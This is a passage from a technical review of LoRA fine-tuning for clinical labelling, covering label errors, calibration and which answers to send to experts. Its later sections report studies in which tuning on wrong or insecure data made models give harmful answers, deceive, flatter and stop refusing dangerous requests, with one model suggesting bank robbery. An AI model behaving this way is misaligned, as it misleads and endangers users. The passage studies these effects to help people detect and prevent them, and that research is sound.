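Correcting a model's labels is faster than labelling from scratch, but reviewers miss some of the errors. Suppose a model labels 80 per cent of a test set correctly and a reviewer fixes three-quarters of its mistakes. Five per cent of the final labels are then the model's uncorrected errors. The model scores 85 per cent on this test set, because those errors count as correct. A second model that is just as accurate but makes different mistakes scores 76 per cent.

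Vargas and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label the rulings first, and then people checked and corrected its answers. GPT-4 Turbo also scored highest in their tests, at 86.1 per cent against 79.4 for the tuned LLaMA-2 70B. It may well be the better model, but the labelling method could also explain a lead of this size. Researchers can measure any such bias by having an expert label part of the test set without seeing any model's answers.

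### When the experts disagree

Test labels contain errors even when annotators work without a model's help. These errors, like those in validation labels, make good models look worse than they are, so a measure of how much the annotators agree helps in judging a score.

In Yoshihara and colleagues' study, three physicians labelled the same 216 notes and at first agreed on fever hardly more often than chance (κ of about 0.02), because they had different rules for notes without a measured temperature. They settled on one definition before testing any model. However, only one physician labelled each of the remaining notes, which made up 70 per cent of the test set.

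More than twenty clinicians graded the discharge summaries in Hudson and colleagues' study, and nobody measured how closely they agreed. The tuned model may have learned roughly an average of their standards. Its weak result on medication changes may be due as much to disagreement among the graders as to a failure of the model.

### Classes with one or two test cases

If a test set contains three cases of a finding and the model recognises all three, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for its recall runs from 44 to 100 per cent. If there is only one case and the model recognises it, the interval runs from 21 to 100 per cent.

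Many medical test sets have classes this small. Yoshihara and colleagues' 151 test notes included no cases of chest pain or shortness of breath, and only one each of dizziness, disturbed smell and swollen lymph nodes. The researchers grouped the symptoms into nine categories and averaged the nine F1 scores. One category, "other symptoms", had only five positive findings. Missing one would lower that category's F1 from 1 to 0.89 and the macro-F1 by 0.012, over a third of the tuned model's lead over Claude.

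Scores are just as uninformative in the opposite case, when almost every test report has the finding. Of the 72 kidney reports in Liu and colleagues' test set, only four had no cancer. A program that always answered "cancer" would score 94.4 per cent on that question, more than the second annotator's 93.1. The tuned model scored 98.6, but with so few cancer-free reports, that is little guide to how often it would wrongly report cancer in healthy tissue.

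Frydman-Gani and colleagues left out the 27 concepts with fewer than three cases in the training or test notes. This makes their averages more stable but limits them to the more common concepts.

Micro-F1 can hide poor performance on rare classes. *Classifying American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status* tested models on rating how ill patients are before an anaesthetic. With short inputs, LLaMA-3 with LoRA had a micro-F1 of 0.879 but a macro-F1 of 0.333. BioBERT, a much smaller biomedical text model, reached a macro-F1 of 0.469 after fine-tuning. A hospital that cared most about rare, severely ill patients would probably do better with the smaller model, if the test set included enough of them for the difference to be reliable.

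## Does the tuned model's confidence show which answers to check?

A hospital that runs a tuned model on thousands of reports can't have a radiologist check every answer, but it can have one check the answers with the lowest confidence. The idea predates language models. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) traces it to Chow's "reject option", a rule for balancing errors against unanswered cases, and cites a mammography model that handles the clear cases and passes the rest to radiologists.

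The usual measure of confidence is the probability the model gives to its chosen answer. It helps show which answers to check if wrong answers tend to have lower probabilities than right ones. To estimate how many errors remain among the unchecked answers, the hospital also needs good calibration, meaning that the probabilities match how often the answers are right. Models tuned on few examples usually give probabilities that are much too high.

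### Expected calibration error

Researchers measure calibration by sorting the test answers into groups by confidence. In each group they compare the average confidence with the share of answers that are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) · |share rightₖ − average confidenceₖ|,

where nₖ is the number of answers in group k and N is the total. Suppose a model has labelled 200 reports:

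| Confidence | Reports | Average confidence | Right answers | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 40 | 0.80 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 140 | 0.98 | 126 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.056 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.081, or 8.1 percentage points. A radiologist who checks the 60 answers with confidence below 0.9 would catch 21 of the 35 errors, compared with about ten from checking 60 answers at random.

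A low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful for choosing which answers to check. A model that gave all 200 answers a confidence of 0.825 would have an ECE of zero, because 82.5 per cent of them are right, but the radiologist couldn't use those scores to decide which answers to check first.

### Why few examples lead to overconfidence

For a yes-or-no finding, the model computes a score z for its chosen answer and converts it into the probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Once the model gets every training label right, further training can still lower the loss by making the scores larger. The table shows the effect of larger scores for a model that gives the same score to every answer and is right on 90 per cent of new reports.

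| Score | Probability | Average loss on training reports, all right | Average loss on new reports, 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.80 |

The model is well calibrated in the first row, but further training moves it towards the last row. A small training set makes this worse because the model soon gets every example right, and the same number of training steps repeats each example many more times.

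Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, found this pattern when they tuned Llama3-8B with LoRA on school science questions. Calibration was best early in training, and further training raised accuracy only slightly. The final model answered 81.3 per cent of the harder questions correctly with an ECE of 17.2 points, so its average confidence was about 98 per cent.

Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, measured the effect of training set size by tuning Qwen3-8B with rank-8 LoRA on Winogrande, where the model must choose between two ways of filling a gap in a sentence. With 160 training examples, the model was right 71.7 per cent of the time and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 26.4 points. With 10,234 examples, it was right 85.9 per cent of the time and its ECE was 5.3 points. The average test loss after training on 160 examples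 was 3.03. If nearly all of that loss came from wrong answers, then when the model was wrong, it typically gave the correct answer a probability of about one in 40,000.

The shortage of examples accounts for only part of this overconfidence. Every run had 5,000 steps of four examples each, so the model trained on each of the 160 examples in the small set 125 times and each of the 10,234 in the large set about twice. A shorter run on the small set would probably have produced less overconfidence.

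Low rank doesn't prevent poor calibration. On general language tasks, *HypeLoRA* (Trojan and Gebala, 2026) found RoBERTa about as well calibrated after LoRA as after full fine-tuning. Freezing LoRA's matrix A lowered the expected calibration error but also reduced accuracy somewhat. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) advises keeping the rank low because an unnecessarily high rank may harm calibration, but Samplawski and colleagues found that rank made little difference.

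### What wrong labels add

Random label errors make a model less confident in its right answers until it memorises the errors. Its confidence then rises again, and it may be confidently wrong on new reports that resemble a mislabelled one.

Systematic errors are worse for referral because the model learns them with high confidence. In the earlier example of 1,000 pneumonia reports, a model trained on the faulty rule's labels would give the wrong answer with almost complete confidence on every report that says "cannot exclude pneumonia". A radiologist who checked only the least confident answers would never see these reports. The remedies below can't fix this, since they rely on the same labels or on the model's own probabilities. The LoRA experiments that tested them used datasets with no added label errors, so they don't measure how wrong labels affect calibration.

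### Temperature scaling

The easiest remedy is to divide every score by a single number T, called the temperature. After training, an engineer picks the T that gives the lowest loss on validation examples. With T = 2, a score of 4 becomes 2 and the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.88. The chosen answer stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, used this method on Qwen3-4B, tuned with LoRA at rank 16 to judge from clinical trial articles whether a treatment significantly increased an outcome, significantly decreased it or made no significant difference. Li trained the model on 5,279 questions and fitted T on 654 others. The best T, 1.34, cut the ECE on 1,218 test questions from 3.7 points to 1.7. Li also simulated a perfectly calibrated model on test sets of this size, and its ECE was above 1.8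 points in one simulation in twenty. The scaled model's ECE was below that, so a test of this size can't clearly distinguish it from a perfectly calibrated model.

Temperature scaling divides all of a model's scores by the same number. For yes-or-no questions, this doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, so it makes no difference to a radiologist who always checks the least confident tenth. It does help a hospital that checks every answer below a set probability, or that wants to estimate how many errors remain.

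Temperature scaling needs validation data with correct labels. *Attended Temperature Scaling* (2018) found that it worked poorly when a few per cent of the labels were wrong, and that it was unstable on small validation sets. Suppose random errors have flipped a fifth of the validation labels and the model is right on 95 per cent of the reports. The model will agree with only 77 per cent of the labels, and temperature scaling will pull its confidence down towards 0.77. An engineer who knows the error rate can calculate the true accuracy: (0.77 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.95. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a version of temperature scaling with this kind of correction. It assumes that errors depend only on the true class, so it wouldn't correct for a keyword rule's mistakes.

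### Ensembles of adapters

Another remedy is to train several adapters with different seeds and average their probabilities. If three adapters give "fracture" probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.05, the average is 0.67, and the disagreement shows that the report needs checking. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, pointed out that this takes little extra memory because all the adapters share one fixed model. But the model has to run once for each adapter.

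Li avoided the extra runs by merging three LoRA adapters into one of rank 48, whose update is exactly the average of the three adapters' updates. The loss was only 0.005 higher than when Li averaged the three models' probabilities.

### Bayesian versions of LoRA

Ordinary training produces one pair of matrices A and B, although many other pairs would fit 300 reports about as well. Bayesian methods estimate a probability distribution over the possible pairs. They draw several adapters from it, often ten, and average their predictions. Where the training data don't determine the answer, the adapters should disagree and the average confidence should fall.

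Two older methods set the pattern for later ones. Laplace-LoRA, from *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), trains an adapter in the usual way and then fits a bell curve around its parameters. The curve is wide in directions where changing the parameters barely affects the loss. *BLoB* (2024) learns the distribution during training, with an average and a spread for each entry of the adapter matrix A. It trains about 1.4 times as many parameters as plain LoRA, according to *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025).

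That 2025 paper introduced ScalaBL, which needs far fewer extra parameters. It places r random numbers between B and A, one for each rank, and learns their averages and spreads. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) introduced TFB, which adds random noise to a finished adapter without further training. It searches for the largest amount of noise that leaves the loss almost unchanged.

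Samplawski and colleagues compared these methods on Winogrande and on SLAKE, a set of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. For SLAKE, they tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, which reads images and text, on 1,681 questions. The table shows the ECE in points, averaged over four seeds.

| Method | Winogrande, 160 examples | Winogrande, 640 examples | Winogrande, 10,234 examples | Radiology images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
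| Plain LoRA | 26.4 | 22.7 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| Temperature scaling | 13.2 | 12.6 | 5.8 | 3.2 |
| Ten adapters | 25.2 | 19.8 | 5.2 | 8.2 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 17.7 | 18.9 | 2.3 | 10.9 |
| BLoB | 12.6 | 10.8 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| TFB | 23.1 | 19.9 | 4.1 | 8.1 |
| ScalaBL | 15.2 | 12.5 | 2.3 | 3.7 |

Ten adapters hardly helped with 160 examples, probably because they were all overconfident on much the same questions. Temperature scaling did nearly as well as BLoB there and had a lower loss (0.64 against 0.72), but the researchers fitted the temperature on 30,164 validation examples, far more than someone with 160 training examples would have. The radiology result is more realistic because it used only 355 validation examples. But it had only 358 test questions, so a difference of a point or two between methods is probably due to chance.

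Although ScalaBL comes from their own research group, Samplawski and colleagues conclude that temperature scaling is likely the simpler choice for anyone who mainly wants a well-calibrated classifier and can collect validation data. They found the Bayesian methods most useful when the training set is small and the pretrained model has limited knowledge of the field. All of these methods except Laplace-LoRA run the whole model ten times per answer, and Laplace-LoRA needs far more memory than the others.

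Two newer methods from 2026 reduce some of this overhead. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents DALorRA, which gives each rank a random on-off switch and learns how often it should be on. On Llama-3.1-8B at rank 8, this adds only 520 parameters. Across six sets of general questions, the ECE ranged from 7.0 to 17.0 points for plain LoRA, 2.5 to 8.8 for BLoB, and 1.8 to 7.8 for DALorRA. DALorRA's lead over BLoB was mostly within the variation between runs, and the researchers didn't test temperature scaling. Answering with DALorRA still took six to eight times as long as with plain LoRA.

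*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) puts the distribution on a small matrix for each of A and B, then uses trained projections to build the full matrices. Training takes about 1.2 times as long as plain LoRA, and answering takes 1.5 times as long with two samples or 2.8 times with four. The method had the lowest ECE on only two of six question sets with familiar data, but it did better on unfamiliar data.

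### Confidence on unfamiliar data

Lin and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B on elementary science questions and tested it on exam questions in other subjects. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points.

| Method | Elementary science | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 9.8 | 34.2 | 35.2 |
| Temperature scaling | 7.2 | 17.4 | 22.7 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 3.5 | 17.6 | 23.9 |
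| BLoB | 3.8 | 16.4 | 25.3 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 5.7 | 12.9 | 16.5 |

Plain LoRA answered 48 per cent of the health questions correctly, with an average confidence of about 82 per cent. Every remedy narrowed this gap, but the best still left 13 points between confidence and accuracy. A hospital could not have foreseen this from the remedies' low calibration error on familiar questions.

Xie and colleagues save a copy of the model from early in training and penalise the model when its later answers drift from the copy's more cautious ones. This cut the ECE on the harder science questions from 17.2 points to 3.6, with almost no loss of accuracy. When they tuned the model on easier science questions and tested it on unfamiliar common-sense ones, the ECE was 25.4 points with plain LoRA and 12.5 with their method.

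These tests switch to an entirely different subject, whereas a second hospital's reports differ less from the first's. A change of site can still lower a tuned model's scores, as happened with the Colombian psychiatric notes, so a hospital that borrows an adapter should refit the temperature on its own labelled reports.

### How many errors does an expert catch?

In Li's test on clinical trials, which used familiar data, the model's confidence helped show which answers to check. The model got 89 of the 1,218 questions wrong. If a reviewer accepted the 80 per cent of answers with the highest confidence and checked the other 243, they would see 64 of the errors, whereas a random fifth of the answers would contain about 18. The accepted answers would include the remaining 25 errors, an error rate of 2.6 per cent (Wilson interval roughly 1.7 to 3.8 per cent). The 427 most confident answers contained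 no errors, but a reviewer who accepted only those would have to check the other 65 per cent.

Sending the doubtful answers to a larger model worked much less well. Li used Gemma 4 31B, which hadn't been tuned for the task. Sending it a tenth of the answers raised accuracy from 92.7 to 93.4 per cent, but sending a fifth lowered it to 91.7. Gemma was right on only 37 questions that the tuned model got wrong, and wrong on 100 that the tuned model got right.

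A second model can help more when it does well on the cases that the first often gets wrong. *L2D-Clinical* (2026) trains a small program to predict when a tuned BERT model will be wrong, using BERT's confidence and features of the text, and passes those texts to a large language model. Passing on 7 per cent of the texts raised F1 by 1.7 points on a drug side-effect dataset, and passing on 16.8 per cent raised it by 9.3 points on hospital records.

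When a model writes free text instead of choosing a label, there is no single probability to use as its confidence. One option is to ask the model how sure it is, but *Answer or Defer?* cites audits of medical image models whose average stated confidence on wrong answers was between 0.82 and 0.97. Another is to generate several answers to the same question and measure how often they agree. When Zhang and colleagues tried this with DALorRA on open trivia questions, a randomly chosen right answer had higher agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one 82 per cent of the time.

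To catch high-confidence mistakes, a hospital needs checks that don't depend on the model's confidence. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) describes a rule that accepts a diagnosis only if the confidence is above a threshold, the symptoms in the note support it and a language check finds no high risk. A hospital can also have its radiologist read a random sample of the high-confidence answers. If 10 per cent of those answers are wrong, a sample of 100 will almost certainly include some of the errors. If 2 per cent are wrong, there is a 13 per cent chance that the sample will include none.

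## What else changes in a model tuned on flawed data?

Tuning on wrong answers in one field can make a model give harmful answers in others, and tuning on facts that are new to the model can make it forget facts it knew. LoRA doesn't prevent either problem. Correct data usually does much less damage, but it can still make a model less truthful and less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Checking the model's work in its own field, as a radiologist might check its labels, won't reveal any of these changes.

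### Wrong advice in one field, harmful answers in others

In 2025, Betley and colleagues tuned GPT-4o, a large OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security holes. Roughly 20 per cent of the tuned model's answers to questions unrelated to code then expressed or encouraged harm, an effect known as emergent misalignment, as Drake and Eberstadt (2026) recount in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*.

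Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that wrong advice has the same effect. They used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and to give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They tuned GPT-4o on each set with three seeds and asked it 44 questions designed to bring out harmful behaviour. Models tuned on correct answers stayed aligned. Wrong answers caused misalignment in every field, and subtly wrong ones caused slightly more than obviously wrong ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model tuned on bad car-maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

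To find the cause, the researchers looked for directions in GPT-4o's internal vectors that became more active after tuning on wrong answers. The most influential direction is normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the untuned model's vectors produced harmful answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' vectors suppressed them. The researchers suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, and that tuning on wrong answers favours a shift towards a malicious one because this makes all those answers more probable at once. The model would then answer like that character on other subjects.

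These wrong answers were code or full sentences, and the errors were deliberate. A mistaken "fracture present" label doesn't suggest any particular character, so it may not have this effect, but neither study tested such labels. The risk is clearer when a hospital tunes a model to write advice for patients.

### Emergent misalignment with rank-1 LoRA

Turner and colleagues produced the effect in 2025 with much smaller changes to the model. Wang and colleagues report that the adapters were as small as a rank-1 LoRA on a single weight matrix. Turner's team also found that a 14-billion-parameter model could give misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time while 99 per cent of its answers stayed coherent.

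Drake and Eberstadt tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code at several LoRA ranks. A language model then graded 800 answers from each tuned model to eight questions unrelated to code. The share of harmful answers was 10.4 per cent at rank 1, 7.4 at rank 8, 5.1 at rank 32 and 1.3 at rank 64. In a larger test with four seeds, the share averaged 3.4 per cent for LoRA at rank 32 and 0.3 for full fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little freedom to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it uses the harmful character already in the model.

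This trend doesn't show that a higher rank is safe. Most of these ranks were run only once, and the rank-64 adapters also fitted the training data more closely, so the researchers attribute the trend to rank and learning rate together. When they repeated the test on the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the model, harmful answers stayed at about 2 per cent or less at every rank.

Full fine-tuning isn't safe either. After Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter model on about 7,000 pieces of bad medical advice, about 22 per cent of its answers were harmful. Steering the model away from the harmful direction during this training raised the share of harmful answers from about 19 to 28 per cent.

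### How much wrong data does it take?

Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and wrong answers in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. GPT-4o became mildly misaligned when 75 per cent of the code was insecure, but subtly wrong health advice caused misalignment at 25 per cent. The harmful direction was already clearly more active when 5 per cent of the answers were wrong, although the model still gave no harmful answers in the tests.

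Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) covered more mixtures in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* They tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples per run in coding, finance, health and law, with 10 to 90 per cent of the answers correct. In the abstract, they write that 10 to 25 per cent wrong data can "dramatically degrade domain performance", but in the results section they call the effect of the same amounts "insignificant".

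The paper's detailed counts support its results section. The researchers used software to generate 100 test questions per field, and a language model graded the answers on a scale from excellent to dangerous. The table shows how many of about 100 answers were poor or dangerous when the errors in the training answers were obvious.

| Correct answers in the training data | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
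|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |
| 25% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 75% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models did badly when most of the training answers were wrong, and about as well as the untuned model when at least three-quarters were right. Performance improved steeply as the share of correct training answers rose from 25 to 50 per cent, which may partly reflect how the researchers generated the models' responses. They always took the most probable next token, so a wrong answer that a model would give a quarter of the time might never appear. A chat service that samples its answers at random would sometimes give that answer.

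The point for 100 per cent correct data in the researchers' graphs is the untuned GPT-4o. They never tuned a model on correct answers alone, so they can't separate the harm done by wrong answers from the effect of tuning itself. In finance, the untuned model had 89 answers graded "excellent", while the models tuned on 50, 75 and 90 per cent correct data had 17, 14 and 16. In law, the untuned model had 78 and the tuned models had 6, 5 and 9. Since the tuned models' counts hardly depend on the share of wrong answers, much of the drop probably comes from something else about the tuning, such as the style of the training answers.

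The study's evidence is weaker on behaviour outside the four fields. In finance, with only 10 per cent correct data, the share of harmful answers to unrelated questions was 22.5 per cent after training on obvious errors and 38.9 per cent after subtle ones. In law, the shares were 29.7 and 46.5 per cent. Both fields had no harmful answers when at least half the data was correct. The table for health repeats the finance figures exactly, so the health results are missing. The models tuned on insecure code gave no harmful answers, even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure, although Betley's and Wang's groups had both found some. The study generated only the most probable answer, which could again explain the difference, because this method can miss behaviour that appears in a few per cent of samples.

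Adding good data can also hide the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. When the prompt included a coding instruction, models tuned on more insecure code gave more harmful answers. A hospital that tests a tuned model only with general questions could miss behaviour that appears when the prompt resembles the training data.

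Further tuning on correct answers reversed much of the damage. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had tuned on insecure code and trained it for another 35 steps of four examples each. The share of harmful answers fell to 0.1 per cent with secure code and 0.5 per cent with correct health advice. Some other kinds of bad behaviour hadn't fully returned to their original levels even after 180 steps. Wang and colleagues recommend checking the data used near the end of training most carefully. This fits the finding that automatic labels help more when the model trains on them before expert labels.

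### Misalignment in eight separate forms

Most of these studies summarise misalignment as a single percentage. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) introduced EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, invented facts, flattery and dangerous advice. They used LoRA at rank 32 to tune eight open models on each of 13 flawed datasets and tested them on 3,202 items, leaving out any from the field of the training data.

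For each behaviour, they compare the rate before tuning, r, with the rate after it, r′:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

The denominator is how much worse the model could still get. If a model deceives in 50 per cent of the tests before tuning and 70 per cent afterwards, Δ is 0.4. A rise from 0 to 20 per cent would give 0.2. The table shows averages over the 13 datasets. The last two columns give the percentage-point changes in general ability (the average of three tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following) and in the share of coherent answers.

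| Model | Average Δ | Deception | Dangerous advice | Ability | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.172 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.083 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.105 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.088 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
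| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Tuning on correct answers to the same questions caused almost no change in the eight behaviours, so the wrong answers were responsible for the changes. Model size didn't predict the damage. The two newest models were the least affected, but one of them, Qwen3.8-27B, has an unusual design in which only 16 of 64 layers have the attention matrices that LoRA adapted, so the adapter may have had less influence on it.

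The formula can make changes in deception look larger than they are. The models deceived in 46 to 70 per cent of the tests before tuning, so a Δ of 0.425 for Gemma-4-31B corresponds to a rise of roughly 13 to 23 percentage points. Ministral's high scores may also partly reflect lost ability, since a model that makes more mistakes can look more dishonest.

The usual test, Betley's eight questions, tracks the overall size of the change well but can miss individual behaviours. On average, models tuned on insecure code scored zero on the eight questions, but their discrimination measure rose by 0.18. Models tuned on wrong mathematics answers also averaged zero, but their deception measure rose by 0.31. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once per dataset, so some differences between models and datasets may be due to chance.

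### New facts can displace old ones

A dataset can also do damage when its answers are right but new to the model. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) set up the standard experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked a model each question many times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and counted a fact as known if the model always answered correctly and as unknown if it never did. They then tuned the model on a mixture of known and unknown facts and tested it on other facts it had known beforehand. Wrong answers on this test are hallucinations caused by the tuning.

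Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated this with Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The model first learned the question format and answered 93 per cent of test questions correctly. Then it began to learn the unknown facts, and its accuracy fell by about 15 points. The table shows the results at the end of training, in per cent.

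| Training | New facts learned | Old facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters, known facts only | – | 95.8 |
| All parameters | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | about 95 | 81.4 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8 | 83.4 |
| Attention matrices only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| All parameters, with self-distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |

LoRA preserved only 3 to 5 points more of the old facts than full fine-tuning. Training only the attention matrices preserved nearly all the old facts because the model learned almost none of the new ones. LoRA might therefore protect old facts better when applied only to the query and value matrices, as Hu and colleagues usually did, but Kaplan and colleagues applied it throughout the model.

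Self-distillation keeps the model close to an early copy of itself, as in Xie and colleagues' remedy for overconfidence. Kaplan and colleagues saved their copy after one pass.

To find out why old facts disappear, researchers taught the model facts about invented places, which had either realistic names, such as "Bergadena", or random codes. After a million new facts, accuracy on old facts had dropped by 39 points with the realistic names and by no more than 4 with the codes. The small drop with the codes shows that the model has room for a million new facts, so a lack of capacity can't be the main cause.

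Their explanation treats the model's memory as a matrix that turns a vector for a place into scores for possible answers. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, training changes the score of "Greece" for another place, such as Milan, by about

η · s · (k₁ · k₂).

Here η is the learning rate, s depends only on the answers, and k₁ and k₂ are the vectors for Bergadena and Milan. The more alike the two vectors are, the more the new fact changes the answer for Milan. New drug names often resemble existing ones, so a hospital's data may cause more forgetting than random codes would. False statements in the training text are usually new to the model too, so they would add to the forgetting.

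The effect was smaller when Kaplan and colleagues tuned the model on ordinary data, a set of 15,000 general instructions. Its accuracy on 229 facts it had known peaked at 86.9 per cent and then fell to 79.5 per cent, only 2.6 points (about six questions) below its score before tuning.

Fine-tuning isn't a dependable way to add facts. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), a tuned model correctly answered up to 80 per cent of questions that resembled its training data, but none about newly introduced entities with uncommon names. Vargas and colleagues' legal examples also encouraged a model to make up answers, by asking for amounts that the passage didn't contain.

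In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Dang, Hu and colleagues report that they reduced hallucination by adding, late in training, a small number of facts that the model already knew.

### What correct data can cost

In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) measured the side effects of fine-tuning on ordinary public datasets. The study used QLoRA at rank 16 on the attention matrices to tune three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on health, law or finance data, with 9,502 to 15,000 examples and three seeds.

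The table shows two measures, both in per cent. The first comes from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that can lead models to repeat common falsehoods. Each question has several true and false answers, and the score is the share of the model's probability that goes to the true ones. The second is the share of 200 harmful requests that the model didn't refuse.

| Model | Measure | Untuned | Health | Law | Finance |
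|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | Truthfulness | 53.1 | 46.2 | 52.3 | 47.5 |
| Gemma-2 2B | Not refused | 1.5 | 11.8 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Truthfulness | 43.4 | 40.8 | 45.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Not refused | 8.5 | 13.3 | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| TinyLlama 1B | Truthfulness | 37.4 | 36.7 | 37.0 | 35.5 |
| TinyLlama 1B | Not refused | 100 | 97.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |

Tuning on health data made Gemma less truthful and raised the number of harmful requests it didn't refuse from 3 to about 24 out of 200. Llama became slightly more truthful after tuning on law or finance. TinyLlama refused none of the harmful requests even before tuning. These changes are separate from the loss of instruction-following that O'Neill and colleagues measured after many epochs.

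The refusal figures depend on a search for phrases such as "I cannot". In the first version of the study, the search missed refusals written with a curly apostrophe, so Llama seemed not to refuse 70.2 per cent of harmful requests after legal training, when the correct figure was 10.2 per cent. The second version corrects this but still contains an old conclusion reporting that refusals collapsed. The search also doesn't distinguish harmful answers from useless ones, so the table probably overstates how often the models gave dangerous help.

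Paramkusham also tuned the models on data with about 60 per cent of the examples altered, which made no consistent difference to either measure. Most of the changes added misleading sentences or reordered the answer options, and only one finance dataset received wrong labels, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of wrong labels.

Attempts to protect the refusals didn't work. One attempt mixed conversations from a public safety dataset into the training data. The preferred replies in that dataset are mostly helpful answers instead of refusals, and an adapter trained on them alone raised the share of requests Gemma didn't refuse from 1.5 to 24.5 per cent. When the safety data was mixed with the finance data, the share was 2.0, 15.0 or 69.5 per cent depending on the seed. A hospital that tries this has to test the exact adapter it plans to use, because another run of the same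 recipe may behave very differently.
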